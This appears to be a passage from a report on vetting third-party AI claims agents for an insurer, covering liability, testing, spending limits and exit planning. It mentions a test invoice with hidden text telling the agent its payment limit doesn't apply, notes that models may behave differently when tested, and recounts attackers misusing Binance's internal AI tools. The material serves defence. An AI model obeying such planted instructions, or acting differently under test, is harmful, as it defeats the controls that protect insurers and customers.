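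One objection is that this puts the burden on organizations that can see very little. A small insurer can't inspect a base model, force a large provider to answer questions or negotiate its contract. Judge Rakoff raised a similar objection about Madoff's investors when he asked how they could have investigated a broker's internal practices. The Second Circuit answered that courts would take each recipient's circumstances into account. That is fair to small firms when a court reviews what they did, but it doesn't tell them beforehand how much checking is enough. In *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026), community bank executives call for regulatory standards that account for the extra risk they face from vendors.

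Placing heavy responsibility on buyers can also create paperwork without improving safety. A small buyer that can't test a model may send the vendor a long questionnaire and file the answers, mainly to show that it asked.

The two sides partly disagree about what responsibility is for. The first argument works well for deciding who answers to the customer, because the customer needs one company to deal with, but it is weaker on who should finally pay. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply.

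Suppose a base model misreads a handwritten 7 as a 1. The provider could fix this once for $2 million, while 1,000 business customers would have to spend $10,000 each, or $10 million in total, to find the fault and work around it. The provider should bear the cost of that fault. But if the agent misapplies an unusual clause in one insurer's policy, the insurer could discover this for $5,000 by testing a few hundred old claims, and the provider has probably never seen the clause. A large bank may also know more about testing than a vendor with ten employees, so the buyer is not always the weaker party.

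### Making providers liable

The EU is moving partly in this direction. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states must apply it to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume one if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect seems likely. These rules address the information asymmetry because a company can no longer win simply by withholding its records.

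However, the directive would do little for the insurer. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for injury, damaged property or lost data, so it doesn't cover a business's losses or a refused insurance payment. In 2025 the Commission dropped a companion proposal on AI liability that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by a company's fault.

Broader provider liability would also have drawbacks. A provider that serves thousands of vendors can't foresee every use, so it might forbid insurance work or charge everyone more to cover the risk. Buyers might also check less if they expected someone else to pay.

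The insurer could instead compensate the customer first and then recover the money from whichever supplier caused the error, much as a shop refunds a faulty kettle and claims the cost from the manufacturer. This is simple for the customer and still gives the vendor and the provider a reason to fix faults. It works only if the insurer has records showing where the error arose and its contract doesn't cap the recovery at a trivial sum. Otherwise, the insurer is in the same position as if it had sole responsibility.

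### Pooled and official vetting

Small buyers could also share the work. If 50 insurers use the same agent and each would spend $40,000 on a technical review, they could instead pay $8,000 each for a single $400,000 review, which could be much more thorough. They could also negotiate together, since a vendor that ignores one small customer may listen to 50. The 2023 bank guidance suggests this for banks with little bargaining power.

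Official vetting goes further because examiners can demand answers. US bank regulators can examine some services that outside companies provide to banks, and the EU supervises critical technology suppliers under DORA. The state regulators' association has published the questions, documents and risk levels that its members' examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so many small banks can now see in advance what an examiner might ask. The OCC has asked for comments on community banks' experiences with their vendors, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Continues to Reform Community Bank Supervision and Examination*.

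So far, regulators have mostly examined how banks use AI, not the models they buy. The state regulators' questions can help a bank prepare better answers, but they don't give it any new right to get those answers from a vendor. It would help small firms more if a regulator examined each widely used agent once and shared the results with its buyers. But the regulator would need staff who could test these systems, and would have to repeat the work whenever a vendor changed its model.

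Shared reviews work best for what all the buyers have in common, such as the vendor's security and its procedure for announcing changes. Each insurer would still have to test whether the agent correctly applies that insurer's exclusion for slow leaks.

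## A due diligence procedure, worked through

Suppose the insurer handles 10,000 household claims a month and wants an agent to settle the smaller ones. Before contacting a vendor, the insurer can decide how thorough its review should be, because that depends mostly on the job the agent will do.

### Ranking the agent

The insurer asks what the agent could do without a person's approval, and whether anyone could undo it afterward.

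| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person approves each act | Drafts a letter asking for a missing invoice: light review | Recommends refusing a claim: moderate review |
| The agent acts alone | Sorts claims by type: moderate review | Pays or refuses claims: full review |

Human approval counts as oversight only if the person has time to review a payment and reject it. An employee who approves 400 of an agent's payments in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each, so the insurer should treat the agent as acting alone.

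Some actions are harder to undo than they look. The insurer can reverse a refusal in its records within seconds, but by then the customer may have borrowed money for the repairs or given up. The insurer can sometimes recover an overpayment from a customer, but rarely from a fraudster.

The vendor's agent can both pay and refuse claims. The insurer decides to let the agent pay up to $2,000 per claim by itself, but to have people make every refusal. This removes one of the worst risks, that the agent wrongly refuses a claim, before any testing. The agent still needs a full review because it can make payments, whereas reviewing an agent that only drafted letters might take an afternoon.

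### Mapping the suppliers

The insurer asks the vendor to name every company that receives claim data or affects a decision. For each one, it records what the company can see, what it can change and who would tell the insurer about a change. The insurer also applies the look-through measure to check whether its other AI products use the same base model.

Many buyers skip this step. In ProcessUnity's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026*, a survey of 1,465 people who assess suppliers, 58% said their organizations did not assess fourth parties at all. ProcessUnity sells assessment software, so it benefits from showing that current practice is poor.

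If the vendor won't say who made the second model, which checks the agent's payments, the insurer can offer to sign a confidentiality agreement. If the vendor still refuses, the insurer should write "unknown" on the map and assume that the two models share a base model and make many of the same mistakes.

### Grading the evidence

The vendor says its agent never pays above its limit. The insurer could have four grades of evidence for this claim, listed from weakest to strongest.

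| Grade | Evidence that the agent never pays above $2,000 | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor's word | A "yes" on a questionnaire | The limit may be only a sentence in the agent's instructions |
| Paid attestation | An auditor hired by the vendor tested the limit on a sample of payments | The sample may come from other customers with different settings |
| Independent evidence | The insurer's bank records from a three-month pilot show no larger payment | Perhaps no claim in the pilot gave the agent a reason to exceed the limit |
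| Own test | The insurer tries to make the agent exceed the limit and fails | The insurer may not have thought of the right trick |

A document can appear to belong in a higher grade than it does. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*, an automated tool can score the answers a vendor publishes at the first level of STAR for AI and add a badge to the vendor's listing. The answers are still the vendor's own claims, because the tool has no access to the agent.

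The insurer runs its own test on a copy of the system in which no money moves. It submits claims for $1,999, $2,001 and $20,000. It also submits a £1,900 repair claim, which is more than $2,000, and a $3,000 claim that the agent could pay in two halves. One invoice contains hidden text saying that the limit doesn't apply to this customer.

If the agent splits the $3,000 claim into two payments, the vendor's statement may still be literally true, since neither exceeds $2,000. The insurer would learn that it needs a limit per claim as well as per payment. It should then set both limits in its own payment system, so that it no longer has to rely on the vendor's statement. The system would reject any payment that breaks either limit, whatever the agent decides.

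The grades are only a rough guide. Bank records of 50,000 payments could be better evidence than a careless test with ten claims.

### Testing the agent on past claims

The insurer also tests whether the agent reads policies correctly, which payment limits don't measure. It picks 300 closed claims at random from the past year and adds 200 difficult ones, such as those involving slow leaks, handwritten invoices or missing documents. It uses the random claims to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes. The difficult claims help it find faults but would distort that estimate, so it scores them separately.

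The original decisions are an imperfect answer key because adjusters make mistakes too. Two adjusters therefore decide each claim again, without seeing the old decision or the agent's, and a third settles any disagreement. Rechecking only the claims on which the agent and the original adjuster disagreed would take less work, but the insurer would then miss every mistake they shared. The new decisions also show the adjusters' error rate, which is a fairer standard for the agent than perfection.

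Before the test, the insurer writes down what counts as a serious error and how many it will accept. Otherwise a claims department that likes the product may decide afterward that the errors were minor. The insurer withholds the correct answers from the vendor and sets aside other claims for later tests, since a vendor could adjust its agent to do well on claims it has already seen. It also removes customers' names and addresses from the files, because the test sends the files to every supplier in the chain.

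### The rule of three

Suppose the agent makes no serious errors on the 300 random claims. Its true error rate could still be above zero. If the agent fails on a share *p* of claims, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The insurer can find the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

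The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 clean trials, the insurer can rule out a failure rate above about 1% at 95% confidence. On 10,000 claims a month, that still allows up to 100 serious errors a month. To lower that limit to 10 a month, the insurer would need 3,000 clean trials. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

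The rule also applies to each type of claim. If only 30 of the 300 claims involve water damage, the agent could make no errors on those 30 and still get almost 10% of water claims wrong in general.

The trials have to be independent. A set of 300 claims from one hailstorm, with invoices from the same few roofers, would be much weaker evidence than 300 unrelated claims. Running one claim 300 times would show only whether the agent is consistent on that claim.

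Past claims may also differ from future ones. Last year's invoices probably contain few hidden instructions for an AI, but some customers may add them once they know that an agent reads their invoices. The insurer can reduce this problem by running the agent on new claims for a month while adjusters make the real decisions without seeing its answers. Models can also behave differently when tested, so the agent may do worse in real use than it did in tests.

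### The Binance theft

A model that passes every accuracy test can still be dangerous because of what it can access. In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Binance traced the theft to June, when an engineer looking for an AI coding product downloaded a tampered installer (EconoTimes, *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign*, 2026). Binance replaced the computer, but information about the engineer and his colleagues had already leaked.

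In September, someone posing as a project director interviewed another engineer for a job and asked him to download a coding assignment to his work computer. The assignment contained malicious code. On October 20 the attackers used that computer and Binance's internal AI tools to reach the devices of two engineers who worked on the company's wallets, the systems that hold customers' cryptocurrency. On one device they found a token, a kind of digital key, that let them install software on Binance's systems. Nine days later they moved the money in transfers that bypassed the usual withdrawal process. They took 233 million units of one currency, XRP, in about four minutes.

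In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs a security company, identified the use of the victim's own AI as the new element. He said the other steps were conventional and that "none of it required a model". He also pointed to the token's overly broad permission. A more accurate model would not obviously have helped, because nothing in Binance's account of the hack suggests that the tools misunderstood a request.

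It is less clear how much the AI tools contributed. Binance's co-chief executive, He Yi, said in November that the company had loosened some permissions during the year's AI push and would tighten them, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) reports that she thought the theft might be linked to excessive access granted when the company introduced the tools, but that nobody had established the final technical cause. The attackers might have found another way to the two engineers.

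These were internal tools, whereas the insurer is buying its agent from a vendor. But a criminal who took over the claims agent would have its access, whoever built it.

### Permissions, spending limits and a veto

The insurer lists what the agent needs for one claim and blocks everything else. The agent can read the open claim and the customer's policy, but not other customers' files. It can propose a payment to the account already on file, but can't change the account number. It has no access to email, staff records or tools that install software.

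The agent should also have its own login. If it works under an adjuster's login, the insurer can't tell afterward which of them approved a payment. NCCoE (2026), a cybersecurity center at the US standards agency NIST, lists agents using human credentials among the risks in its slides on AI agents. It also lists "access creep", which happens when a system gains permissions one at a time and nobody removes them.

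A limit on each payment isn't enough. A hijacked agent could send 5,000 payments of $1,999 and take almost $10 million without exceeding the $2,000 limit. If the agent normally pays about $280,000 a day, the insurer might set a daily total of $400,000, after which payments wait for a person's approval. The daily limit has to work automatically, since nobody could have intervened during those four minutes at Binance.

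The daily limit also has to cover every way money can leave. Any limit on Binance's ordinary withdrawal process might not have stopped transfers that bypassed that process. The insurer can ask its bank to enforce the daily limit on the account itself, and can keep only enough money there for a few days.

One named person outside the claims department holds the veto. That person, or a deputy, can also switch the agent off after launch. A committee would be slower, and its members might each assume that someone else had looked at the test results.

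### Events that reopen the review

With an annual review, the insurer would discover a change about six months late on average. In the ProcessUnity survey, 27% of organizations received updates on their vendors' risks only once a year, and 18% never received any. The insurer can instead agree in advance which events will reopen the review, and have the contract require the vendor to notify it of them.

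| Event | What the insurer does at once | What it repeats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New base model | Requires a person to approve every payment | The whole test, with claims the vendor hasn't seen |
| New subcontractor | Withholds permission to send it claims | The supplier map and the check of permissions |
| Incident at the vendor or one of its suppliers | Suspends payments by the agent | Any check that the incident calls into question |
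| Refused question | Sets a deadline for an answer | The veto holder's decision, treating the answer as unfavorable |

The vendor may not know about every change, so the insurer also sets triggers based on its own figures. It might reopen the review if adjusters overturn twice as many of the agent's decisions as usual in a month, or if an identity test suggests that a different model is answering.

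Some incidents will come to light only if employees report them. Segal points out that someone who ran a fake employer's code on a work laptop would have to admit to job hunting to report it. He advises companies to promise in advance not to punish such reports. Binance took a harsher approach to training after the theft. According to InternetUA, seven employees who failed a simulated attack received serious warnings and could lose their jobs if they failed again. That may make employees more careful, but also slower to admit a real mistake. The insurer would want an adjuster who had lent the agent her login to report it the same day.

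### Rehearsing the exit

The insurer should practice leaving the vendor before it has to. One morning it cancels the agent's login, sends new claims to adjusters and measures how long the claims take. It tries the old login to confirm that the login no longer works. It also exports the agent's records and opens them without the vendor's software.

A drill can show that the exit plan depends on people who no longer work at the insurer. The insurer receives 500 claims a day, assuming 20 working days in a month. If each adjuster can decide 20 claims a day, the insurer needs 25 adjusters. If it has kept only 10, it would fall behind by 300 claims a day, and after two weeks 3,000 customers would be waiting. It could keep more adjusters, arrange temporary staff or pay for a second agent, but each takes time to set up.

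Adjusters also lose practice if they see only the claims the agent can't handle. The insurer could send a random 5% of all claims, or 500 a month, to adjusters. This would keep up their skills, supply fresh test cases, and let the insurer compare the agent's decisions with theirs.

### What published questionnaires and guides leave out

Buyers can take some of their questions from published questionnaires. The full version of the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG), from the industry group Shared Assessments, has several hundred questions, according to Rescana's *SIG Questionnaire*. The 2026 edition refers to the AI management standard ISO 42001 and offers three levels of detail, according to Shared Assessments' *Coming Soon* (2025). The Cloud Security Alliance lists 247 control objectives for AI, described in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns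 AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). The Alliance's companion questionnaire, *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), has a section in which vendors justify their answers and provide evidence.

These are good sources of questions about security and management, and a vendor can reuse its answers for many customers. But a questionnaire written for every buyer can't cover how one insurer will use the product. ISACA's *Enhancing Third Party Risk Management* criticizes both the SIG and the Alliance's general questionnaire for this, and for relying on generic yes-or-no questions. One of ProcessUnity's own questions is whether there is "a process in place to log all AI model versions". A vendor could truthfully answer yes without ever telling the insurer about a new version.

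The Cloud Security Alliance's own critique of questionnaires, *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk* (2025), accepts that they were once the best option available. Questionnaires are still useful for mapping suppliers and getting written commitments from vendors, but the answers are the lowest grade of evidence.

A guide for buyers can cover more than a questionnaire for vendors. *Planning, Due Diligence, and Contracting for Third Party AI*, Johnson's presentation for Shared Assessments, recommends planning for exit, setting triggers for reassessment and asking for evidence of adversarial testing. It doesn't suggest testing the product on the buyer's own cases, capping what an agent can spend or rehearsing the exit. Those omissions matter more for agents that act alone than for software that only drafts text.

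NIST's NCCoE project deals with agents' identities and access, so it is relevant to the Binance theft but not to whether an agent reads invoices correctly. NIST's broader AI Risk Management Framework, from 2023, tells organizations to measure how their systems perform and to manage risks from third parties. By design, it leaves each organization to decide how much risk to accept, so the insurer still has to decide how many errors it will tolerate.

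### Cost, ritual and large vendors

In the ProcessUnity survey, 63% of respondents said that one assessment took their team more than 40 hours, and 28% said it took more than 160. An insurer with hundreds of suppliers can't spend that much time on each, so its first step is to rank the agent. Most products would get a light review, leaving more time for the few that can move money or harm a customer.

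Reviews can also become a formality, where an organization finds faults and goes ahead with the purchase anyway. In the same survey, before they started using a vendor, only 16% of organizations had finished all or nearly all of the fixes they had asked for, and 18% had finished none. Although 53% believed that their assessments were effective, only 49% measured whether they were.

ProcessUnity also reports that 90% of organizations had a security breach through a supplier in the past year. This doesn't show that assessments fail, because the
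figure isn't compared with one for similar organizations that did no assessments. The insurer can test its own review more directly by planting a fault, such as giving the agent an outdated version of the policy, and seeing whether reviewers who haven't been told notice it. It can also count how many reviews led to a refusal or a change.

The objection that diligence favors large vendors is harder to answer. A company with a compliance department can complete several hundred questions and pay for an audit, while one with ten employees may not reply. Organizations in the survey said that, on average, 27% of their vendors never responded. Giving more weight to the insurer's own test helps small vendors, because running 500 claims costs them little. But the insurer has to pay for its review, and a $60,000 review adds 30% to a $200,000 contract but only 3% to a $2 million one. Buying several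 products from one large vendor will therefore often look cheaper, even if a small vendor has the better agent.

### When a deeper review pays

Suppose a full review costs $60,000 more than a light one that relies on the vendor's documents. Two adjusters each spend half an hour on each of the 500 test claims, for a total of 500 hours, or $30,000 at $60 an hour. Specialists spend 160 hours, which costs $16,000 at $100 an hour. The remaining $14,000 pays for preparing the files and rehearsing the exit.

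Whether the review is worth this depends on six figures:

- *q* is the chance that the agent has a serious fault, here 10%.
- *d* is the chance that the review catches such a fault, here 70%, since some faults will appear only after a later change.
- *f* is the chance that the review wrongly rejects a sound agent, here 5%.
- *S* is the yearly saving from using the agent instead of adjusters.
- *L* is the yearly loss from a serious fault, beyond what adjusters' own errors would cost.
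- *C* is the extra cost of the review, here $60,000.

If the insurer keeps the work in-house whenever the review rejects the agent, the expected gain from the review in the first year is

*q* × *d* × (*L* − *S*) − (1 − *q*) × *f* × *S* − *C*

For an agent that saves $600,000 a year but could wrongly pay for $3 million of excluded repairs, the review is worth 0.07 × $2.4 million − 0.045 × $600,000 − $60,000, or $81,000. With these figures, the review pays for itself if the chance of a serious fault is above about 5%.

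The table compares this agent with the same agent under closer supervision and with one that decides injury claims. Each figure is the expected first-year benefit relative to keeping the work in-house.

| Agent | Saving | Loss if faulty | Light review | Full review | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pays repairs, with few checks afterward | $600,000 | $3 million | $300,000 | $381,000 | Full review |
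| Pays repairs, with weekly checks | $550,000 | $750,000 | $475,000 | $404,000 | Light review |
| Decides injury claims | $200,000 | $8 million | −$600,000 | −$123,000 | Keep in-house |

In the second row, an adjuster spends 20 minutes on each of 50 randomly chosen claims every week, which costs about $50,000 a year. This check should reveal the fault within three months, after a quarter of the loss has occurred. The check is worth more than the full review because it also catches faults that arise after the purchase. An insurer with a limited budget might therefore do better to spend it on monitoring than on a longer investigation before signing.

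However, this calculation counts only the insurer's money. If the agent could also refuse claims, customers would bear much of the harm during those three months, and the insurer should not use that period to find faults it could have found with old files. The 10% is also a guess. An insurer with no basis for such a figure should try several and see whether the best choice changes.

For injury claims, the insurer would still expect to lose money on the agent after the full review, because the review misses 30% of serious faults and each could cost $8 million. The review would have to catch at least 86% of serious faults for the agent to be worth buying. Until the insurer can test that well, it could have the agent summarize injury files while its adjusters make the decisions.
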